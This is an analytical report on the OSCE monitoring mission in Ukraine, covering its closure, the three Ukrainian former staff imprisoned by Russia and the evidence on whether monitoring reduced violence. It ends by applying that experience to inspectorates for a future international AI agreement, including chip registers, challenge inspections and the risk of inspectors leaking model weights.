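ZMINA's *Had they detained foreign nationals, there would have been a greater outcry* (2026) describes how Russian and Russian-controlled media ran a campaign to discredit the OSCE in March and April 2022, while the remaining staff faced growing intimidation and harassment. On 31 March Russia blocked renewal of the mission's mandate. The mission stayed open in a limited administrative form while Poland, which chaired the OSCE that year, looked for a way to continue it.

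In April the authorities in Donetsk and Luhansk declared the mission illegal and began arresting its local employees. They detained at least six people and later released three. In March the OSCE had promised local employees one-year contract extensions, but it then cancelled the contracts of those living in the two areas, saying their association with the OSCE might be putting them in more danger. Former staff told Miller and Liechtenstein that the decision left people without pay, insurance or security guarantees. The cancellations also seem unlikely to have protected them, since the authorities could learn from the abandoned files who had worked for the mission.

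On 28 April the OSCE announced that it would close the mission. Poland's foreign minister, Zbigniew Rau, said that Russia's position "left us with no choice", The Kyiv Independent reported. Most of the remaining staff lost their jobs at the end of May, and a small group stayed on to wind up the mission. In June, Wittkowsky wrote that much of the equipment left in Ukraine had already been destroyed, damaged or lost.

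### Three men in Russian prisons

| | Job | Charge and sentence | Last reported location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maksym Petrov | Interpreter, Luhansk | Treason, 13 years (September 2022) | Chelyabinsk region |
| Dmytro Shabanov | Security assistant, Stakhanov forward base | Treason, 13 years (September 2022) | Omsk region |
| Vadym Golda | Security assistant, Donetsk | Espionage, 14 years (July 2024) | Tambov region |

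The authorities in Luhansk accused Petrov and Shabanov of passing information to American intelligence and tried them behind closed doors. Russian prosecutors said that in 2021 Golda had collected information for a foreign intelligence service on industrial sites in the Donetsk region, and that missiles later struck those sites. The OSCE rejects all the charges. The strikes are weak evidence against Golda, because the location of a large factory is seldom secret.

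Reports differ on the length of Golda's sentence and the date of his arrest. The Columbian reported a 16-year sentence and an arrest in September 2022. The Insider's *Germany, France and the UK demand Russia release three Ukrainian former OSCE* (2026) gives the sentence as 14 years, and the OSCE dates all three arrests to April 2022. The court sentenced the other two men in September 2022, so The Columbian probably confused the dates.

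The court in Golda's case also ordered the confiscation of 43 armoured cars belonging to the mission. The convoys abandoned 43 cars in Russia, so these are probably the same ones.

The OSCE maintains that the men "still enjoy their functional legal protection as OSCE staff" (The Moscow Times, 2024). Such protection normally covers what officials did in their work even after they leave the job, so neither the end of the mandate nor the cancelled contracts should have removed it. The OSCE had sent its Ukrainian employees letters explaining these rights on 2 March 2022, but the letters could help only if the people making the arrests respected them.

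Russia has since moved all three men out of occupied Ukraine. Shabanov went to a penal colony in Siberia's Omsk region in March 2025. Petrov was on his way to the Chelyabinsk region by the end of that July, according to *OSCE staff member Maksym Petrov is deported to Russia* (2025) by ULAG, a Ukrainian legal group that represents his and Shabanov's families. ULAG says that Petrov's captors tortured him and denied him medical treatment. His lawyer told SHR Monitor that he entered a prison hospital for tuberculosis patients that October, but that the authorities did not tell his family the diagnosis.

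Golda last contacted his family on 15 October 2026. Relatives later learned that he was in a prison medical facility in the Tambov region that treats tuberculosis and addiction. They say he has never had either condition. The Insider found no official information about his health. Leaders of the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly pointed out that the Fourth Geneva Convention prohibits deporting protected civilians from occupied territory.

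Diplomats have kept raising the case. Five ambassadors to the OSCE met the men's families in July 2026, according to ULAG's *The Ambassadors of Switzerland, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Finland to* (2026). On 12 November Germany, France and the United Kingdom demanded that Russia free the men, say where it was holding them and give them medical care. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, repeated the call for their release at an OSCE meeting in Lugano on 3 December, as h.ua's *Рада міністрів ОБСЄ у Лугано* (2026) reported.

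### Why local staff could not leave the risk behind

International monitors had a contractual right to return home to countries at peace, but Ukrainian employees in Donetsk lived in the place the monitors were evacuating. To leave, they had to abandon their houses and perhaps elderly parents, and either cross a front line or travel through Russia with a Ukrainian passport. Men who stayed also risked conscription into forces fighting their own country.

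Their citizenship also made them easier to prosecute. Treason is ordinarily a crime against one's own country, so the court in Luhansk had to treat Petrov and Shabanov as owing loyalty to the local authorities to convict them of it. That claim would have been hard to make about a foreign monitor. A foreign monitor could still have been charged with espionage, but would also have had a government outside the war to negotiate for them.

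The title of ZMINA's article comes from the complaint that the detentions would have caused "a greater outcry" if the detainees had been foreign. The 2014 abductions offer some support for this. The eight monitors came from eight countries, including Russia, and the OSCE's chair raised their case with Putin in person. All were free within about a month, while the three Ukrainians are in their fifth year of detention.

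Nationality explains only part of the difference. In 2014 Russia denied that it was fighting in Ukraine and had just agreed to the mission, so it had an interest in getting the monitors released. By April 2022 it was openly at war and had closed the mission. If Russia had arrested foreign monitors then, they too might have spent years in prison, but they had already left.

The OSCE hopes to monitor any future ceasefire in Ukraine, and AFP reports that senior OSCE officials visited Moscow in February 2026. ULAG argues that a mission cannot work until Russia releases the three men. Friedrich and Mackiewicz want Russia and Ukraine to guarantee the safety of any new monitors, but say the detentions cast doubt on the value of a Russian guarantee. Such a guarantee would also have to cover local employees explicitly and remain in force after a mission closes, since the men were arrested after the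 foreign monitors had left.

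## Whether the monitoring reduced violence

The mission cost about 100 million euros a year and put its staff in danger. Its defenders say it informed the outside world, reduced shooting near the contact line and helped to contain the war. There is good evidence that it informed outsiders, but much weaker evidence that it reduced local violence, and Russia's invasion in 2022 counts heavily against any claim that it deterred a wider war.

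### What the information did

Governments, journalists and researchers relied on the mission's reports, but the armies needed them less. In *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* (2025), a study for the American research institute RAND, Charap, Haberman and colleagues point out that Russia and Ukraine have their own surveillance equipment. In their view, monitors are useful because they provide a neutral account. If monitors confirm one side's complaint about shelling, that side has an alternative to firing back. Without a neutral account, either side can invent a violation to justify its own.

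Monitoring could plausibly reduce violence by exposing violators to criticism, but the mission could make little use of this because it did not say who had fired. Verjee and Sticher write in The Loop that governments also responded selectively. Western states mostly condemned violations by the armed formations, while Russia and its allies emphasised Ukraine's. Criticism from a violator's own supporters would have carried more weight, but it was rare.

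Monitoring may even encourage some violations. Charap and colleagues cite research by Verjee suggesting that a side may break a ceasefire because it knows the monitors will notice, either to send the other side a message or to see how outsiders react.

### Truces that faded

The sides repeatedly renewed their ceasefire pledge, often on a symbolic date. One renewal took effect just after midnight on 8 March 2019, International Women's Day. The OSCE's *Daily report* (2019) recorded fewer violations in both the Donetsk and Luhansk regions after midnight than in the hours before. A week later, the mission's daily report again recorded more violations in the Donetsk region than the day before, but fewer in the Luhansk region.

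The August 2018 truce for the new school year had a small effect. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE SMM reports hundreds of truce breaches in Donbas*, Hug, the mission's deputy chief, reported that violations had fallen 10 per cent over a week, but that there had been at least 370 since the truce began. A lull at the start of the 2016 school year ended quickly. The OSCE recorded three explosions in the Donetsk region in one reporting period, then 26 on 3 September and 43 on 4 September.

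*What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most ceasefires in other conflicts suffer minor failures within ten days, and that larger failures tend to come between 65 and 193 days. Outside monitors tend to reduce large-scale violence but not minor clashes.

Charap and colleagues write that the February 2015 agreement "did dramatically reduce the intensity of the fighting" in eastern Ukraine, although violations continued almost daily. But the mission had already been in the country during the heavy fighting of the previous summer and winter, so its presence alone cannot explain why the war became quieter after February 2015.

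### The drop of July 2020

The longest calm began on 27 July 2020, when the sides put additional measures into effect to strengthen the ceasefire. Recorded violations fell from 623 a day to 33, too large a drop for missed explosions to explain. In mid-November, Ukrinform reported that the mission had described the situation as relatively calm for the sixteenth week in a row. Violations had risen from 238 in one two-week period to 469 in the next, but that was still about 95 per cent below the 8,900 that Ukrinform had reported for two weeks in late 2019.

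The average of 623 a day before the truce was already below the 2019 average of about 820, so the fall was not just a return to normal after a bad month. Civilian casualties are a partial check, because counting them does not depend on a monitor hearing a shot. The mission had confirmed 103 by mid-November 2020, compared with 145 by early December 2019. Mines kept the 2020 figure high, and shelling caused very few of the casualties after July.

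The monitors probably deserve little of the credit for the fall in violence. They were running about a quarter fewer patrols in the east than earlier in the year, and violence fell because those in command ordered their troops to hold fire. The monitors may have helped the truce last by showing each side that the other was also complying, but they had been doing the same work for years with much less success.

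Ceasefire violations gradually increased again after the truce. The mission recorded 253 on 13 December 2021, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM spots over 250 "silence" breaches at week-start* (2021). That was typical, since the mission's running totals imply an average of about 250 a day from January 2021 to early February 2022. This average was more than seven times the level of late 2020 but less than half the level before the truce.

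### Windows of silence

The mission can more plausibly claim to have stopped some of the shooting for a few hours at a time. When shelling broke a water pipe or power line near the contact line, the mission asked both sides to stop shooting around the site while a crew repaired it. Monitors called this a "window of silence". The mission facilitated 2,743 of these windows in 2017–2019, more than two a day.

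In the early years, Ukrainian and Russian officers at the Joint Centre had to agree to a pause in the fighting. Monitors then patrolled both sides of the contact line at the same time to check that the pause was holding. The OSCE called these "mirror patrols". If shooting started, the monitors could identify which places were unsafe and contact the officers responsible.

These truces tie the mission's work to a result much more directly than the monthly violation counts do. The mission asked for a pause, and residents got their water back if the pause held and the crew finished the repairs. But the total does not show how many pauses held, and commanders may have agreed partly because people on their own side needed the water. Friedrich and Mackiewicz, otherwise critical of the mission's results, call these truces "a notable exception to the rule". Verjee and Sticher also credit the mission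 with local successes, but conclude that its counting of violations did little for compliance.

Russia and Ukraine have continued to stop fighting for some repairs without the mission. *Localized ceasefire in effect for crucial Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant repairs* (Hyatt, 2026) reported such a truce on 5 December. Strikes had cut the plant off from its external power line, and emergency diesel generators were keeping its safety systems running. Both governments have an unusually strong interest in avoiding a nuclear accident, so they might not stop fighting to repair a village water pipe. *Short of a Ceasefire*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, proposes using windows of silence more widely while talks continue, both for repairs and for collecting or exchanging the dead and wounded.

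### Why the effect of patrols is so hard to measure

Olga Scripovscaia, the mission's Donetsk team leader, said in 2017 that the new forward patrol bases had increased the monitors' presence in the east and allowed more patrols near the contact line, the OSCE reported. The increase in patrols does not show that soldiers fired less because monitors were living nearby.

No published study appears to use the mission's data to estimate how much its patrols reduced violence. Such a study would need to compare places with more patrols to similar places with fewer, which is hard because the mission sent its monitors where the fighting was worst.

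Suppose there are 100 explosions a day near one village and 20 near another, and the mission opens a base in the more dangerous village. If the base reduces the explosions there by a quarter, to 75, that village still has almost four times as many as the one without monitors. A simple comparison of the two would make it look as if monitors increase violence.

Comparing the same village before and after the base opened would not solve the problem. Monitors who live there hear more of the shooting, so their count could rise even if the shooting fell.

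The timing of truces also makes their effect hard to measure. A statistical study of ceasefires in many countries, *Bayesian hidden Markov models for latent variable labeling assignments in conflict research* (2021), found that violence tends to escalate in the two weeks before a ceasefire begins. If a front that normally has 500 violations a day has 900 just before a truce and then returns to 500 by itself, the truce will seem to have cut violence by 44 per cent.

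Researchers could avoid the selection problem by finding a time when patrols changed for reasons unrelated to the fighting. The explosion that killed Joseph Stone in April 2017 led to one such change. The Kyiv Post reported that on 5 May Hug announced a fifth consecutive week of falling violations, but that he said this was partly because the mission had restricted its patrols. The mission had also stopped flying its drones. The decline had started before the explosion, so the restrictions cannot explain all of it. But researchers cannot tell from the mission's own counts how much of the decline was a real drop in shooting and how much was shooting the monitors missed. They would need a measure that does not depend on patrols, such as seismic recordings.

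Research on other conflicts is more encouraging. Charap and colleagues find that studies consistently link outside monitoring to more successful ceasefires, though scholars disagree about how it helps and whether it does so independently of other factors. They also review work by the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna, who studied wars from 1947 to 1997 and found that peace lasted longer with peacekeepers than without them, even after accounting for how difficult each conflict was. But peacekeepers are often armed, and Fortna measured how long peace lasted after a war, whereas the mission was unarmed and worked in a war that never fully stopped. These studies are a good reason to include monitors in a ceasefire, but they don't measure what the mission achieved in Ukraine.

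### Containing the war or prolonging it

In the foreword to the OSCE's five-year study, Apakan, the mission's first chief monitor, calls the mission an "early warning and containment tool" and attributes the absence of violence outside eastern Ukraine partly to its teams in those areas. He often said that the mission's presence helped to reassure civilians and stop the conflict from spreading.

The fighting did stay mostly in two regions until 2022, but there are explanations other than the monitoring. In Kharkiv, for instance, Ukrainian police retook the government building that protesters had seized, and the government kept control of the city. Monitors may have calmed local disputes that would otherwise have turned violent, but nobody can count how often this happened. Apakan was not a neutral judge of the mission, because he had led it.

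Friedrich and Mackiewicz argue that the mission "inadvertently stabilized a violent status quo" and served as a placeholder for a stalled political process. In their view, monitoring that continues when violations are routine can give governments the illusion that they have dealt with a conflict and give residents false hope, while only postponing worse violence. They add that some people consider the mission's greatest achievement to be that it lasted so long.

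The diplomacy of those years lends some support to this criticism. The February 2015 agreement called for local elections by the end of that year in the areas held by the armed formations. Charap and colleagues recount that the leaders of France, Germany, Russia and Ukraine extended the deadline by a year, then let it pass without acknowledging it. At their 2019 summit they endorsed the elections again but set no date. France and Germany had invested much prestige in the process and did not want to admit failure.

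Without monitors, governments might have paid less attention to the war instead of trying harder to end it, and residents would have lost the repair truces. The delay may also have helped Ukraine. Russian analysts cited by Charap and colleagues complain that Kyiv used the ceasefire to build up its army. Both Apakan's defence of the mission and the case against it depend on guesses about what would have happened without it.

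It is clearer that the mission did not prevent the wider war. Verjee writes that its failure to deter escalation may now seem obvious. Friedrich and Mackiewicz reply, in effect, that nobody designed it to do so. Charap and colleagues think that even an extremely effective monitoring system cannot stop a determined aggressor, who already intends to attack and does not need reassurance about the other side. It would be unfair to blame unarmed monitors for the invasion, but their eight years in Ukraine are not evidence that monitoring prevents invasions.

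### A longer line and fewer people

Planners of a new ceasefire must first decide what counts as the ceasefire line. Kemp puts the front at more than 1,000 km, and The Deep Dive's *Ukraine Aligns US, Europe on Ceasefire Breach Triggers* puts it at roughly 1,400 km. Charap and colleagues count 3,300 km because they include the coast and the international borders that Russian forces could cross.

At the density of past peacekeeping missions, about 100 troops per kilometre, a 3,300 km line would require about 330,000 peacekeepers, which Charap and colleagues call "an impossibly high number". The OSCE mission had 689 monitors, fewer than two per kilometre of contact line. At that density, a 1,000 km front would need about 1,600 monitors. The difference arises partly because peacekeepers often do more than watch, so governments would have to decide what a mission should do before deciding its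 size.

None of the recent proposals relies on large numbers of monitors. Kemp, like Charap and colleagues, would use drones, satellites and ground sensors for much of the monitoring. Friedrich and Mackiewicz suggest starting with a small, experienced team and expanding it gradually. They would also let residents upload videos of military activity to a website, where staff would check the videos for manipulation.

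A wider gap between the armies would make the monitors' job easier. Charap and colleagues report that past ceasefires lasted longer when at least 2 km separated the troops, but they think the gap in Ukraine might need to be much wider because of drones and long-range weapons.

### Penalties agreed beforehand

The old ceasefire had no agreed penalties, and almost every new proposal includes some. Charap and colleagues list several possibilities:

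- punishing the soldiers who break the ceasefire, or their commanders;
- letting the other side take a military step that the agreement would normally forbid;
- restoring sanctions automatically, as in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, an arrangement known as "snapback".

Friedrich and Mackiewicz would aim the penalties specifically at Russia, because they see it as the aggressor that needs deterring. They want the system in place before any monitors arrive, with a threshold high enough that a single rifle shot does not trigger it. If Russia will accept only a ceasefire without penalties, they advise Ukraine and its partners to consider walking away.

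The Kyiv Independent, citing the Financial Times, reported that Ukrainian, European and American officials discussed a timetable for responding to Russian breaches in December 2025 and January 2026. A breach would lead to a diplomatic warning and a response by the Ukrainian army within 24 hours. If the violations continued, a coalition led by Britain and France would send in forces. A larger attack would bring a Western military response, backed by the United States, 72 hours after the first breach.

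Such a timetable requires someone to determine quickly who broke the ceasefire, which the old mission often could not do. Radar that traces shells back to their source would help. Automatic penalties would probably work best for large attacks, when there is little doubt about who is responsible. A side could still do a lot of damage by keeping each violation just below the threshold for penalties.

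The European Union is preparing a "snapback" mechanism that would lift sanctions on Russia gradually if Moscow complied with a peace agreement and restore them immediately if it did not (Nowakowsky, 2026, *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism*). The EU could impose this penalty without Russia's consent, which a penalty written into the ceasefire would require. But Washington has already relaxed some restrictions on Russian energy, and any relief that Russia gets without a peace agreement reduces its incentive to comply with one.

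### Who would lead, and where the talks stand

In January 2026, officials at talks in Paris said the American military would lead the monitoring of any ceasefire line, using sensors, drones and satellites to look for attacks by either army, according to the Belarusian news site Charter 97 (2026). European countries would lead a separate force to deter Russia, with American intelligence and logistical support.

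The OSCE is also ready to help monitor a ceasefire "should participating States agree and conditions allow", its chair, Ignazio Cassis, said after meeting Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (Interfax-Ukraine, *OSCE stands ready to contribute to monitoring ceasefire*, 2026). Cassis said Kyiv had become more open to an OSCE monitoring role and would be "grateful" for one (UNN, *OSCE declares readiness to monitor future ceasefire between Ukraine and Russia*).

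An American-led operation would not need approval from all 57 OSCE states, so Russia could not end it by blocking a mandate in Vienna. Russia could still refuse to let American staff and drones into the territory it holds, though it would find satellite observation harder to prevent. Russia might be more willing to admit an OSCE mission because it would have a say in it from the start, but the Special Monitoring Mission's experience suggests that this would not guarantee good access.

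The two armies will also need a way to talk to each other, whoever leads the monitoring. GCSP's *Third-party Support for Ceasefire Mediation in Ukraine* (2026) recommends a joint military body that outsiders would supervise, advise or support technically. The old Joint Centre had no outside supervision.

No ceasefire was in force along the front in early December 2026, and no monitors were in place. According to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Is Ready for a Front-Line Ceasefire. What Stands in the Way?* (2026), Zelensky has said that Ukraine would stop fighting along the current front without recognising Russia's annexations. Moscow is demanding more territory and opposes a European force. Fenbert's *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (2026) reported that American-brokered talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November ended without a breakthrough, but with a promise to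 invite the Europeans to further talks.

Ukraine's European allies have since agreed on a format for those talks, with separate working groups on territory, ceasefire monitoring, security guarantees and the future of European security. Nowakowsky reported on 7 December that Russia had not accepted the format and that the next round had no date.

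## What the mission's experience means for inspectors of an AI agreement

As of December 2026, no international body inspects AI development and no treaty limits how far it may go. Researchers have nonetheless drafted inspection terms in some detail. These terms draw mainly on precedents from nuclear and chemical arms control, so applying the mission's experience in Ukraine to them requires inference. That experience is most useful for judging what would happen if a powerful member stopped co-operating.

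### Chips, data centres and training runs

AI companies train their most capable models in data centres with thousands of specialised chips. During a training run, the chips adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Researchers measure a run's size by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Anyone who copies the finished weights can use the model without repeating the training.

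To check a limit on AI, governments would need to know where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026). Finding the chips is much like finding howitzers, but checking their use is harder because a chip looks the same whatever it is calculating. A monitor could identify a violation by seeing a howitzer inside the forbidden zone, but an inspector who sees 10,000 chips in a declared building can't tell by looking whether their use breaks the agreement.

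*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the same institute, proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so owners of smaller clusters could do little forbidden training.

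Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but expect the search to become quite difficult for those with fewer than 100.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin School, Harack, Trager and colleagues compared many possible agreements instead of proposing one. They judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as already deployable, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

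### Auditors by invitation

The closest existing arrangements to an AI inspectorate are American and voluntary. On 29 September 2026 Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a one-page safety accord at the White House. They promised internal controls and independent audits, and President Donald Trump plans a 10-person oversight board (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

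An invited auditor can learn a great deal and still be unable to publish it. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recently examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

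Like the mission's duty to report blocked roads, that right let readers see where the gaps were but not what was in them. Unlike a patrol at a closed checkpoint, METR's researchers had seen the missing evidence. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk staff's, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. All of this depends on the company's consent, whereas treaty inspectors would also need access to companies and governments that would rather refuse.

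### What the proposals say about inspectors

The draft treaty gives most of the power to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. A technical body under the Council would co-ordinate the checks. Declared data centres would face continuous monitoring, which could include resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network use, and reruns of declared calculations.

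Inspectors could visit suspected secret sites at short notice, in what arms-control treaties call challenge inspections. The host state would have to let them in within 24 hours of the Council's call for an inspection. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

No state would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. Disagreement over such a quota can block an agreement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens with a dispute from early 1963 over how many on-site inspections a nuclear test ban should allow each year. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

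Several of the draft's articles touch on nationality. Both the inspected state and the state that requested a challenge inspection would have to approve the inspectors. The United States and China would place auditors inside some organisations that might do banned research. Foreign inspectors might get less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres, which would rely more on automated monitoring.

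The article on challenge inspections does not say who would employ the inspectors or whether their governments could recall them. These were two of the main problems with secondment in Ukraine. Requiring both sides to approve the inspectors would also let the inspected state reject the most capable candidates. Iran used a similar right in September 2023 to bar several experienced nuclear inspectors.

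A bigger weakness is that the Council would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. China or the United States could therefore block an inspection on its own territory without having to refuse inspectors entry. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the draft's consensus rule is closer to the OSCE's. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

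The draft partly makes up for this by having the United States and China also run their own verification, using satellites and other intelligence. A state with credible evidence of a dangerous project could act alone, first with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military force. A blocked inspection would not automatically trigger any of these responses.

Harack and colleagues discuss what inspectors would do but not what citizenship they should hold. They take no position on whether an international institution is desirable, and they leave aside most questions of enforcement. They warn that a state hosting a jointly run verification site could seize it or limit which staff and equipment enter.

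A third proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would leave trial inspections of data centres until the fifth phase of building an international regime. The history it cites gives reasons for going slowly. Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control during the Cold War. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets.

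### Three ways to staff an inspectorate

The Russian monitors in Ukraine showed that including a government's own nationals can help win its consent but damage everyone else's trust. An AI inspectorate would face a more serious version of this problem because its secrets would be worth more. A patrol plan is of little use once the patrol is over, but a copy of a model's weights could save a rival the whole cost of training, and a chip design could save years of engineering.

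One option is to use mixed teams that include citizens of the parties. This would make consent easiest to win, because Washington and Beijing would each trust what their own people saw. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites, is a good precedent. Those inspectors openly worked for their own governments, whereas the Russian monitors in Ukraine were supposed to be impartial members of a shared staff, so any loyalty to Moscow was a breach of trust.

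The risk of leaks from mixed teams depends on what they inspect. Harack and colleagues think an inspector walking through a data centre would be very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive, because the inspector has come to see the layout, the hardware and its connections. But American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, which may require a licence. The United States would probably have to write an exemption for inspectors before any Chinese citizen could examine advanced chips closely.

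A second option is to hire only third-country nationals. Neither party could then place its own intelligence officers on the staff, but both could still try to recruit staff members. It would also be hard to decide which countries are neutral. A Dutch company is the only supplier of the machines that make the most advanced chips, and Beijing might not regard a British or Japanese inspector as neutral. Scher and colleagues believe that the United States and China would insist on verification based on their own analysis, so a staff without their citizens might satisfy neither government.

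The remaining option is to employ nationals of the parties but keep them away from sensitive data. Friedrich and Mackiewicz recommended something similar for future ceasefire missions. The draft treaty would make this restriction less useful, because its technical body would have to pass everything it received or generated, unfiltered, to the United States and China. An American analyst at headquarters might be unable to open a file that the US government already had. Secrets would be safe only if inspectors never collected them. The draft does require challenge inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement.

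The number of inspectors with access to model weights may affect the risk of a leak more than their nationality does. Suppose 200 inspectors have access and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Hiring only third-country nationals might halve each person's risk, but the chance of a leak would still be about 63 per cent. Reducing the number with access from 200 to 10, with the same mix of nationalities, would lower the chance from 87 per cent to about 10 per cent.

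Harack and colleagues want to go further and let computers do most of the sensitive checking. Both sides would inspect a data centre in a neutral country, and the inspected state would send encrypted records there. Software that both sides had examined would test the records and release only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

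If the software could not settle a dispute, a human assessor might look at selected data and report only whether it complied. The assessor would remember what was in the data, so Harack and colleagues suggest barring assessors from working for any government or leading AI company for some years. They also consider making assessors live in isolation, but think this would be unworkable in most cases.

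The mission's experience seems to support dividing the work. Mixed teams that include nationals of the parties could count chips and watch the gates, where their presence would help most with consent and would expose few secrets. A handful of assessors hired directly by the inspectorate could handle the disputes that software cannot resolve. No inspector would need to take away a copy of a model.

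### How much computing a refusal buys

A patrol delayed for a day in Ukraine might miss a few howitzers leaving a field. If an AI inspector were kept out of a facility for a day, the amount of computing they missed would depend on how many chips were running inside.

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second, or close to 10¹⁵, in the number format the draft treaty uses as its standard. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If training uses 40 per cent of their capacity, 10,000 chips would together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. They would need 25 million seconds, or about 289 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on advanced AI. A site with 100,000 chips would need about 29 days.

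| Chips | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

These time estimates are somewhat high. Chips twice as fast would halve them. Scher and colleagues' estimate for 16 chips assumes a less precise number format and 50 per cent utilisation, which would make training about two and a half times as fast as in the table.

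If a site refused to admit inspectors for a week, it could complete about 2 per cent of a run of 10²⁶ operations with 10,000 chips, or 24 per cent with 100,000. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴, a site of either size could finish a banned run within the week. A deadline for admitting inspectors that is reasonable for one limit and one size of site may therefore be useless for another.

The draft's 24-hour deadline works fairly well for secret sites. Finishing a banned run in a day would take about 29,000 chips, and Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find data centres well below that size. The steps before an inspection are slower. A state that receives a complaint has five days to clarify, but 10,000 chips could finish a banned run in three days.

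At a declared site with 100,000 chips, visits alone could not enforce the limit, because an operator could start and finish a banned run overnight, while the inspectors were away. Monitoring would have to be continuous, as the draft requires.

A refusal can also hide a training run that has already finished, because the operator could use the time to send the weights elsewhere and erase the logs. Searching people and vehicles would not stop the transfer, since the operator can send the weights over a network. Scher and Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that monitoring a data centre's network traffic would reduce this risk. An agreement could also require the site to disconnect from outside networks as soon as the Council calls an inspection.

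Recent models have made high limits look weaker. In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were among the most capable available, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A limit of 10²⁶ would have allowed all of these models, many of which used far less. At 10²⁵ operations, 100,000 chips could train such a model in under three days.

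A user of the forum LessWrong called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*). Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers most of the models and that the strongest may have used more computing power. The draft treaty's limit is a hundred times lower, so it is less exposed to this problem, but better training methods will keep making any fixed limit less effective.

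Scher and colleagues expected that the limits would need to change, and their draft lets the head of the technical body change them for 30 days in an urgent case. For a change to last longer, the United States and China would both have to agree. The OSCE's members never updated the mission's tasks because they feared they could not agree again, and the two countries could leave an outdated limit in force for the same reason.

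OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure, which Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, discusses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). AI companies would set common limits on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss tracks ability more closely than a count of operations does, but it misses whatever the model learns in later stages. Inspectors would also have to test the model itself instead of counting chips, which would bring them much closer to the weights.

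### Turning obstruction into a breach

Much of the obstruction in Ukraine was hard to challenge because the terms were vague or breaking them carried no penalty. An AI agreement could avoid some of this by setting obligations that inspectors can check against a list or a time limit.

**Inspectors need inventories before they inspect.** Neither side in Ukraine gave the mission the baseline information it needed. Under the draft treaty, each state would have 120 days to submit a register of its chip clusters, listing locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. A state that missed the deadline would clearly be in breach. Each state would also have to update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. To give states a reason to comply, an agreement could also require them to keep unregistered clusters switched off.

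Inspectors could compare the register with factory and sales records, because only a few companies make advanced chips. If the records showed that a country had bought a million chips and its register listed only 970,000, the gap would justify an immediate challenge inspection, because the missing 30,000 could finish a banned run in 23 hours. Harack and colleagues point out that the more of the known supply a state accounts for, the fewer chips it can be using in secret. The mission could not check howitzers this way, partly because weapons could arrive across an open border.

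Inspectors could examine a random sample of the chips at a site rather than all of them. If 1 per cent of the chips in the register were missing or swapped, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Sampling would not reveal a site that the state had never declared.

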